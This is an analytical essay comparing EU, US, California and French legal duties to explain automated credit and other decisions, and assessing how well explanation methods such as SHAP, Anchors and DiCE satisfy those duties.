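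The Court of Justice sided with Selbst and Powles on the main point, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court used the recital to interpret a binding article, without treating the recital itself as binding law.

D&B had not itself refused the phone contract, but the Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

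### What the Court required

The judgment specifies an explanation's audience, content and purpose. In paragraph 55, the Court says the main purpose is to enable people to express their point of view on the decision and to contest it. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to do so "in a real, profound and promising way", but the Court required only that they can do so effectively. The stated purpose does not include helping people qualify next time.

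Under paragraphs 58 and 61, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the specific result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union adds in its press release that the person must understand how the controller used that data. For the refused loan, the lender would have to say that it used this applicant's income, job and two defaults, and describe how they led to a score of 0.8. A ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants would not be enough.

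The form of an explanation depends on its audience. Under paragraphs 58 and 59, it must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible to the person it concerns. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. An applicant given the full formula of a credit model with hundreds of inputs probably couldn't find the part that mattered. A description of every step might use ordinary words but run to many pages. Under paragraph 61, a company can't avoid explaining a decision just because the calculation is complicated.

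In paragraph 62, the Court suggests that the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. It fits the required form well but the purpose less well because, as Freiesleben and colleagues argued, a counterfactual by itself doesn't show that a decision was wrong.

The explanation also depends on which data the company varies. If D&B's score used the kinds of data on the expert's list, a true counterfactual might be that CK would have passed if she had been a man or lived in another district. D&B would have little reason to choose a counterfactual that might point to discrimination, and the Court did not say who should choose.

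People have to use a different part of the law to find mistakes in their data. Under paragraph 63, that part is the opening words of Article 15(1), which give people access to the data itself. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's default should therefore ask for the data as well as an explanation. CK was also entitled to the credit profile that D&B had sent to the operator, and D&B had to explain any difference between that profile and the result it had given her.

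### Trade secrets and who checks the explanation

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. Trade secrets should not be a reason to refuse the person all information.

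A judge or official could therefore examine the other customers' scores on CK's behalf. But the Court did not accept the Vienna court's view that CK herself must receive enough information to check whether the explanation was accurate.

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the Court left a serious weakness by excluding technical information, because companies can then choose what they explain and have an interest in avoiding blame. A sensible-sounding letter may reassure people without giving them anything they can use to challenge the decision. Explanation methods can also give contradictory accounts of the same model, and in his view the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. He expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to cause delays, because the authorities are already overloaded. For high-stakes decisions, he would rather require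 models that people can read directly.

Metikoš is right that checking is difficult, but he overstates two points. The Court held that sending someone a formula is not enough, but that ruling doesn't prevent a company from including one with a readable explanation. And a false explanation breaks the law, because the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied".

But the recipient may never notice. CK became suspicious because D&B's account of her good credit contradicted the refusal. If D&B had sent her a false account that fitted the refusal, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. The case also supports Metikoš's point about delay, since the Court answered more than five years after CK won her first ruling.

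### Three sets of duties in the AI Act

Philipp Hacker and Jan-Hendrik Passoth, in *Varieties of AI Explanations Under the Law* (2022), distinguish legal duties to explain by their function. Some explanations enable people to act, for example by exercising a right, while others serve technical or protective functions. They describe the GDPR as enabling rights, and find technical and protective explanations in contract, tort and banking law. The AI Act contains several kinds of duty, and the main ones apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these systems are listed in Annex III, which covers areas including employment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment (usd, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

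Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it puts a system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show authorities that the system complies with the Act. It covers the system's general logic, what the developers designed it to optimise, the relevance of its parameters and the rationale for key design choices. The applicant has no right to see this documentation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to let public bodies that enforce laws against discrimination ask the market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance with the Act, for such documents. That authority can get them from the provider or deployer.

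Articles 13 and 14 are about the people who use the system. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and any features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and override it. A software firm that sells a credit model to a bank would have to enable the bank's staff to judge what a score of 0.8 means and when to disregard it.

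Only Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces its text. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in Annex III under a heading other than critical infrastructure. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

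Unlike the GDPR's right, this one covers decisions that humans make with the help of AI, and it requires an explanation of the decision as well as the AI's output. A bank, for example, would have to explain whether a score above 0.5 led automatically to a refusal or whether a loan officer could have made an exception. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article comparing the two rights, concludes that they complement each other despite their similar wording.

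Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't provide it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, states in a footnote that Article 86 will not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent" suggest that a person could use Article 86 to ask for whatever the GDPR leaves out.

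BEUC also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the reading of Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both protect fundamental rights. It concludes that an explanation must help people recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. The shared wording is a good reason to require explanations that people can use, but a weaker reason to expect a bank to report on the quality of its supplier's training data, which the bank may know little about. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines, and it would like deployers to explain their decisions without being asked.

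### Which parts of the AI Act apply now?

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law's preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the law also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger ones.

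Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. People therefore already have the right formally, but they face two obstacles to using it.

First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm this postponement. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

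The second obstacle is Article 111(2), which may matter for longer. For high-risk systems on the market before Chapter III applies, including all those in use today, the Act binds providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, the article would exempt a bank from Article 86 as long as its current credit model stayed largely unchanged. The exemption does not cover the Act's prohibitions, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

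A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the preamble discusses it mainly in terms of product design and certification. Until one does, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which requires deployers of high-risk systems on the list to tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them. The article is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it too does not apply until December 2027. Someone who doesn't know that a bank uses AI is unlikely to ask what role it played in a decision.

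Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman. However, they will have little to enforce on the high-risk duties until those duties apply.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that would make it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is necessary for a contract. The proposal is in a separate part of the reform package, which has not become law. usd expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

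### Consumer loans in the EU

People who apply for ordinary consumer loans have a newer right under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. The directive required EU countries to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The right exists whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The consumer can ask for human intervention and, as part of it:

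- get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- give their own point of view
- ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision

A lender that refuses an application must also say whether it used automated processing and how the consumer can contest the result.

This is the most useful of the EU provisions for the applicant who was refused a loan. It covers both the output and the decision, and it puts the applicant in contact with someone who must review the case. An applicant with evidence that illness caused the defaults could present it to that person. But the reviewer works for the lender, and the directive does not require the lender to change its decision. CK would gain nothing from the provision, because an ordinary phone contract is not a loan.

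### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This adverse-action notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't give as the reason that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

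Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The commentary describes more than four reasons as unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scoring system can identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different lists of reasons, just as different background sets can in SHAP.

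The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance from 2022 and 2023 that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for giving vague or inaccurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

The notice can still be very short. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. For the refused loan, "recent defaults" and "income" might be enough. The applicant wouldn't learn that the threshold was 0.5, how much each factor counted, or that an income of 1,200 euros a month and no default in the past year would have led to approval.

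Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can help an applicant get evidence for a challenge. If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, it must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant about their rights to a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The applicant could find the stranger's default in that report. Such a notice may not explain the lender's own model at all, yet it could be more useful to this applicant than a full set of SHAP values.

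### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulations are closer to the GDPR. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision maker. They do not apply if someone who understands the output also reviews the other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

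A covered business must give people a notice before it uses the technology on them, and the notice must include how the technology works and how to opt out. The business doesn't always have to offer an opt-out, for instance if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Afterwards, people can ask what the business used the technology for, how the technology processed their information to generate an output about them and how the business used that output. The business normally has 45 days to reply and may leave out trade secrets. Unlike the Court of Justice, California does not require a company to submit those secrets to an authority or court first.

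California's rules mention lending, but they may do little for people who are refused a loan, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. This includes most of what a consumer tells a bank in a loan application, so Californians refused by a bank will usually have to rely on the federal notices. The state's rules should matter more to people rejected by an employer or landlord.

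### Fines over unexplained refusals

The largest recent German case closely resembles the refused loan. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company had automatically refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked why, it did not give them enough information. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, it replied with boilerplate text.

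The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the fine, which made up more than 60% of the roughly 775,000 euros in GDPR fines that the authority had imposed that year. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that when software makes decisions about people, the organisation must be able to explain the main reasons in an understandable way.

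Enforcement Tracker records that Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros in May 2023 after a similar complaint. The bank had automatically rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income. *Zu guter Letzt* (2025), a newsletter by the German law firm Loschelder, reports what it calls a comparable case, in which the Dutch authority fined a financial services company 2.7 million euros.

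These cases show that ignoring a request or answering it with stock phrases can be expensive, though a fine doesn't get a rejected applicant a credit card. They give companies less guidance on how good an explanation has to be. Hamburg's announcement doesn't include a model answer or reveal why the software refused people with good credit.

People can also go to court themselves. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* describes a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The regional court in Bremen awarded him 1,000 euros in damages and barred automated SCHUFA scores that put people at a legal disadvantage. The court ruled on the use of the score, not on how well it was explained.

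### Does any of these laws require a justification?

None of the laws on credit or automated decisions described so far clearly requires a decision maker to argue to the affected person that the decision was acceptable. The American rules are the most explicit about this. According to the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but the lender doesn't have to explain the connection.

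The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal ground for automating a decision, such as necessity for a contract. That ground justifies the use of automation rather than the decision itself, so a lender may have a good reason to automate and still wrongly refuse an applicant. The AI Act requires technical documentation to include reasons for the main design choices, which comes closer to a justification, but the documentation is written for authorities.

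Regulators' language can be ambiguous. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must "justify" automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". The usual German verb for this, *begründen*, can mean to justify something or to give reasons for it. Kamp added that people must be able to understand the decision, which suggests the second meaning.

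Article 86 leaves the most room for a stronger explanation. The "main elements" of a loan refusal could be just the score and the features behind it, or they could include the lending policy and the reason for the threshold. Górski's view that EU law entitles borrowers to a legal justification fits Article 86 better than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, where the Court required only an explanation of the procedure and principles the company applied.

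Public bodies often have to explain more than private companies do. France's administrative code requires public bodies, but not private lenders, to give written reasons for many unfavourable decisions about individuals. The reasons must set out the legal and factual considerations behind the decision. An agency that refuses a benefit, for example, has to name the rule that permits the refusal and the facts that make it apply to the person. This is a limited justification, because the agency doesn't have to defend the rule itself.

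The table compares the laws as of December 2026. The purposes of the American and French rules are inferred from what they require.

| Law | Audience | Content | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Affected person | Technical explanation: the procedure and principles applied to their data. The data themselves are available on request | Giving a point of view and contesting the decision | General information when the company obtains the data; the rest normally within a month of a request |
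| AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities | Technical explanation of the system, with reasons for design choices | Checking compliance | Before the system goes on the market; for Annex III systems, applies from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and its staff | Technical explanation: instructions, limits and help with interpreting outputs | Proper use and oversight | With the system and during use; for Annex III systems, applies from December 2027 |
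| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision; possibly some justification | Not stated; BEUC reads it as enabling complaints | On request after the decision; formally applies since August 2026, with doubtful effect so far |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer | Technical explanation of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Giving a point of view and getting a review | On request; national rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
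| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit applicant | Technical explanation: the principal reasons | Detecting discrimination and learning what counted against them | Notice within 30 days of a completed application |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumer | Grounds for contesting: the source of the report and access to it | Correcting errors | With the notice of refusal |
| California's privacy regulations | Affected person | Technical explanation: how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output | Opting out and understanding the decision | Notice before use; answers normally within 45 days; existing users must comply by January 2027 |
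| French administrative code | Person who receives an unfavourable decision | Justification: the legal and factual basis | Judging whether to appeal | In the written decision |

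## How well do explanation methods match the legal requirements?

None of these laws specifies whether a lender should use SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search, so somebody has to decide whether a method's output would satisfy, for example, the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. This is hard partly because computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by transparency. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, research on explanation methods treats transparency as a property of the algorithm alone. In law, transparency concerns the dealings between a system, its developers and owners, its users and society at large. It is a means to other ends, such as accountability, which is the ability to establish who is to blame when a result is wrong. A lender that scores people with a short, readable formula has a transparent algorithm, but applicants can't hold the lender to account for a formula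 they don't know exists.

Gyevnar and colleagues prefer to ask which design decisions help or hinder the law's aims. They think it is a mistake to read legal requirements as engineering instructions. They also point out that many explanation methods themselves meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. If a software firm sells a sound credit model with an unsuitable explanation method, it is unclear whether an assessor should judge the two together or separately.

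### Turning an article into a list of properties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure the match by scoring ten explanation methods against the AI Act. A lawyer on the team grouped the Act's duties to explain and coded each by who receives the explanation, what it explains (one output, the system, or the model's behaviour as a whole) and when. The team then translated the duties into seven properties that a method can have, in three categories:

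- Faithfulness has three parts: naming only features that influenced the output (no false positives), leaving out none that did (no false negatives), and covering the model's full rationale (completeness).
- Robustness combines stability with resistance to specially designed inputs that manipulate an explanation (adversarial robustness).
- Complexity combines sparsity with the level of detail.

For Article 86, they require sparsity but not completeness or detail, and for the technical documentation under Article 11, they require the reverse. So the audience affects the score only indirectly, through the assumption that an affected person needs a short explanation and an authority needs a full one. The list doesn't include the explanation's purpose.

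Article 86 itself mentions none of these properties, so each entry in the list is the team's interpretation of the article.

### The score for Article 86, worked by hand

Sovrano and colleagues rated every method from 1 (the property is absent) to 5 (fully present). These are their ratings of four methods on the properties they require for Article 86. RuleSHAP imitates a model with a set of if-then rules, guided by SHAP values.

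| Property | Legal weight | SHAP | Anchors | RuleSHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 1 (mandatory) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| No false negatives | 1 (mandatory) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stability | 1 (mandatory) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.5 (partial) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 1 (mandatory) | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A third weight, 0.75, is for properties that are preferable but optional, and none of those applies here. The calculation has two steps. The first gives each category a score w, and the second averages the categories:

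w = Σ (λ × r) ÷ Σ λ

S = F × (sum of the w's ÷ number of categories)

- λ is the legal weight of a property.
- r is the method's rating divided by 5.
- F is the filter for scope and timing. It is 1 if the method can provide the kind of explanation the article requires, at the required time, and 0 otherwise.
- S is the final score, between 0 and 1.

Article 86 requires a local explanation after the decision. SHAP can provide one, so F is 1:

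- Faithfulness: (1 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.0
- Robustness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.8
- Complexity: (1 × 0.6) ÷ 1 = 0.6
- Final score: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.8

For Article 86, the filter removes only one of the ten methods, the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output across everyone changes with a feature. For Article 11, which calls for a global explanation before the system goes on the market, it removes four local methods: LIME, Anchors, DiCE and CEM. SHAP scores highest for every group of articles in the study, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11.

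### How an unstable method comes second

Anchors is the runner-up for Article 86:

- Faithfulness: (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.7
- Robustness: (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33
- Complexity: (1 × 1.0) ÷ 1 = 1.0
- Final score: (0.7 + 0.33 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.68

Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability, a property that is supposed to be mandatory. Its sparsity, or brevity, makes up for this because each category counts for a third of the total and sparsity is the only property in its category. Stability counts for two ninths, and the two faithfulness properties, which share a category, count for a sixth each. Sparsity therefore counts twice as much as not leaving out a factor that mattered, even though all four properties have the same legal weight.

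The lowest rating also earns 0.2, although it is meant to show that the property is absent. A method with the lowest rating for stability and full marks for everything else would score 0.82, higher than SHAP.

Suppose a lender runs Anchors twice on the same refused application. The first rule includes the two defaults and the low income, and the second includes the defaults and the size of the loan. Both rules might be true of the model, but the applicant's idea of what counted against them would depend on which one the lender put in the letter. Keeping the letter short doesn't seem to make up for this problem.

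A minimum rating for each mandatory property would prevent such trade-offs. Sovrano and colleagues mention minimum thresholds, but their formula has none. If the minimum were 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify for Article 86. Even without a minimum, Anchors would drop to fifth place, behind RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE, if each property were given its legal weight directly, without categories.

Sovrano and colleagues tested whether their rankings depended on the legal weights by raising and lowering the weights by up to 0.2. The order of the best methods stayed the same. But this doesn't test how much the rankings depend on the ratings, and the scores below SHAP's are very close. RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE all score 0.67. One more point for RuleSHAP's sparsity would raise its score to 0.73 and put it in second place.

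### Where the ratings come from

ChatGPT produced the first estimates of the ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then reviewed them against the research literature and changed every one, though the estimates may still have influenced the final ratings. The ratings are also relative to the ten methods compared, so a method could get a 5 even if all ten were poor.

The formula treats these ratings as quantities. Once the ratings are averaged, a 5 for SHAP and a 2 for LIME imply that SHAP is two and a half times as faithful, but experts may agree only that it is more faithful.

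SHAP's ratings are open to question. Its 5s for faithfulness are based on exact SHAP values, but software usually estimates these from samples. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) names SHAP and LIME as methods that don't necessarily describe the model correctly, because they rely on sampling. SHAP's 4 for stability also seems too high, since Hwang and colleagues found that two runs on the same borrower often ranked different features first. If SHAP had the lowest rating for stability, it would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors.

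Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance, and they have not yet tested the scores on real systems. But they also write that the score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". The warning is more accurate, because a lender could use a method that scored a perfect 1.0 and still break Article 86 by leaving out what the loan officer did with the 0.8.

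The score also doesn't measure whether the refusal was justified or whether the explanation gives the applicant grounds for contesting it. Its narrower use is to help engineers choose among explanation methods once they have decided to use one.

### Five technical and five legal demands

Sovrano and colleagues built on an earlier comparison that produces no score. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, list five technical and five legal desiderata, or things an explanation should ideally have. The technical ones can all be measured:

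- Complexity is how hard the explanation is to understand. One measure is the number of conditions in a rule.
- Fidelity is how often predictions based on the explanation agree with the model's.
- Accuracy is how often those predictions agree with what really happened.
- Robustness here means only stability.
- Homogeneity is whether fidelity is the same for different groups, such as men and women.

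The legal list has five requirements. The content of the explanation must fit every law that applies to the decision (normativity), and the explanation must serve the aims of those laws (purposefulness). The other three requirements concern form and delivery. The explanation must be truthful, intelligible and easy for the person to obtain (accessibility).

The legal requirements match the technical measures only in part. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues connect truthfulness with fidelity, accuracy, robustness and homogeneity, and intelligibility with complexity. Accessibility has no direct technical counterpart, because it depends on things like whether the lender has a web page where applicants can find their explanation. Normativity and purposefulness determine which explanation method is suitable, so they come before any measurement.

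The link between truthfulness and accuracy seems doubtful. Suppose the lender's model wrongly predicts that an applicant will default. An explanation that correctly predicts repayment is accurate but unfaithful, because it misdescribes what the model did. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs a faithful explanation, because an accurate one can hide the model's mistake.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues propose working in a loop. The organisation first uses the applicable laws and their aims to choose an explanation method. It then checks the resulting explanation against the technical desiderata and the three legal ones about form and delivery. Finally, it returns to the laws to see what is still missing and starts again if necessary. For a refused loan, the last step might show that the applicant knows which features raised the score but not whether the lender was allowed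 to use them.

They hold that the legal requirements are qualitative and that nobody can assess them without knowing the circumstances. Sovrano and colleagues, by contrast, give a numerical score for how well a method meets a legal article. Both can be partly right. It makes sense to measure how often LIME's formula agrees with the credit model. But whether a letter enables someone to contest a refusal depends on what the letter contains, what the person already knows and who will hear the complaint, so it can't be a fixed property of LIME.

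Different laws also require different things from the same method. Fresz and colleagues compare company law, data protection law, and the law on product safety and liability. In company law, the person who needs the explanation may be the decision maker. Directors who rely on a model's recommendation and lose the company money may have to pay compensation unless they prove that they didn't breach their duties. They need to check whether the recommendation is plausible, whereas an applicant wants to question it. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods don't fully meet the requirements of any of these fields, mainly because explanations may be incorrect and there are no good estimates of how confident one can be in them.

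Several additional properties describe the process around an explanation method. "Counterability" is whether people have a way to object to a decision or its explanation, and "constancy" is whether somebody can save the explanation and examine it later. A rating of SHAP could not include these properties, because they depend on the lender.

### From a legal duty to a letter

One can also start from the duty and work towards the software. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, describe each legal requirement under nine headings. Three of them are the recipient, the content and the goal. The others are:

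- the source of the requirement, such as a statute, a regulator's guidance or company policy
- whether the explanation comes before or after the thing it explains
- whether the organisation gives it without waiting for a request
- the event that triggers it
- whether it applies to one case or to all
- whether it is mandatory or only recommended

A "legal engineer", who has legal training and works with the programmers, fills in the headings. Software then finds the required content in an audit trail (a record of the data, people and steps behind a decision) and words it to suit the recipient and the goal. Tsakalakis and colleagues avoid generative AI for this because they want explanations that don't depend on imprecise, probabilistic techniques.

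They tried the scheme on an invented British loan applicant called Alex. In its first letter, the bank tells Alex that it refused the loan because of a negative credit history, identifies three late payments by their record numbers, and explains how to send in new evidence and ask for a review. In a later letter, the bank accepts Alex's evidence about two of the payments and offers a loan. The first letter therefore contains real grounds for contesting the refusal, and writing it required a record of which entries the bank had used but no explanation method.

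The bank's staff get more information than Alex, including the score (715) and the threshold (750). Their version also says that the score could have justified a loan of up to £10,000, but the bank ruled this out because it differed too much from the amount requested. Alex's letter mentions none of this, so it doesn't explain why the bank didn't offer a smaller loan. The scheme lets the organisation mark content as restricted, and Tsakalakis and colleagues give a scoring model's weights as an example. A lender in the EU couldn't rely on its own label to keep such information from the applicant, because a court or authority makes the final decision on trade secrets.

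The audit trail also could not show how much each feature had counted towards the decision. Tsakalakis and colleagues expect that applicants would need this information too when a machine learning model makes the decision. An explanation method could supply it, so the method and the audit trail complement each other.

They left out a suggestion from the EU's former data protection advisory body that lenders should tell people they regularly test their scoring for fairness, because such a statement means little unless people can check it. They argue that if an explanation is meant to let someone contest a decision, it must enable that person to assess whether the decision was lawful, as well as being understandable.

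Their second example shows how a detailed explanation can help with this. A child called Chris doesn't get a place at his parents' preferred school. The letter lists the school's five admission criteria and the number of children admitted under each. Chris qualified only by distance from the school, where he ranked 33rd, and the last child admitted on that basis ranked 18th. The numbers admitted add up to 185, but the school has 175 places. This is presumably a slip in the sample letter, but real parents who received such a letter could spot the discrepancy and ask about it.

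For Article 86, Tsakalakis and colleagues list the AI system's role and the elements of the decision that would help someone contest it, such as the inputs, where they came from and the features used. This list is closer to the article's wording than properties like stability and sparsity are. But they say the elements of the decision need breaking down further, and that translating a law into such requirements can't be fully automated.

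Staff from the credit agency Experian and from Southampton City Council judged the sample explanations in two focus groups. They all thought the explanations went further than what their organisations already provided. The participants produce explanations or answer requests for them at work, and none took part as a refused applicant or a disappointed parent.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

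In a small study, *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed the output of explanation methods to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts imagined that they were legal consultants inside a bank. The bank's model, trained on German credit records, refused anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more and was right in about 82% of test cases. All nine experts saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked overall. Each also saw two of three local explanations:

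- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- two altered applications from DiCE that the model would have approved
- a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one giving the reason for the refusal and the other a way to get a different result

The table summarises their opinions.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Did it help them understand the decision? | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could a customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
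|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Not at all for some, partly for others | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Mostly, with open questions | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, with open questions | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE | 4 | Anything from not at all to very well | Divided between no and unsure | Divided |

There were too few answers for the differences between methods to mean much, and the results for LORE come from only four people. Overall, several explanations helped the experts understand the decision to some extent, but none got clear support as a way to check that it was lawful and fair. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. They found that the experts' view of compliance was closely connected with whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights.

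One expert thought the DiCE explanation would be "great to make a customer happy", because it tells people how to improve their creditworthiness, but said it didn't help assess the risk of discrimination. Another called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". Many wanted plain text to go with the charts. In two of the six interviews, the expert argued strongly for adding a justification showing that the decision was lawful.

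Each expert judged the explanations for two refused customers whom the model had classed as high risk, one correctly and one wrongly. Whether the model was right made little difference to their answers. One expert wrote that they would need to know how the model worked whatever the result.

These opinions don't fit well with SHAP's first place for Article 86. This may be partly because the experts were applying a different law and some found charts hard to read, a problem good writing could fix. But the experts also judged whether a person could act on the explanation, which Sovrano and colleagues don't score.

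The study has limits beyond its size. Most of the experts were academics whom State and colleagues found through their own professional networks, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told the experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. The experts therefore had doubts about the methods even without considering that a bank could choose its explanations to hide something.

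### What methods supply and what institutions must add

In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a risk-scoring system that the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. According to Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues' summary of the judgment, the state had not given people enough information to understand a decision or to be convinced that it was lawful. SHAP values might have helped people understand a risk score, but the state would still have had to show that the score was lawful.

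The same division of labour applies to the refused loan:

| Layer | What explanation methods supply | What the institution must add |
|---|---|---|
| Technical explanation | Each feature's contribution to the 0.8, a rule that was enough for refusal, or a change that would have led to approval | The threshold, the part played by any loan officer, a check that the wording matches the model, and a warning if the results vary between runs |
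| Justification | At most, evidence for a factual claim within it, such as that the applicant's district did not affect the score | The policy or legal rule behind the refusal, the reason for choosing 0.5, and evidence that the lender follows its policy in other cases |
| Grounds for contesting | Signs of a possible error, such as a counterfactual in which a larger debt would have led to approval | The two default entries and their sources, the stored model for rerunning a corrected file, a way to submit new facts, and a reviewer who can reverse the refusal |
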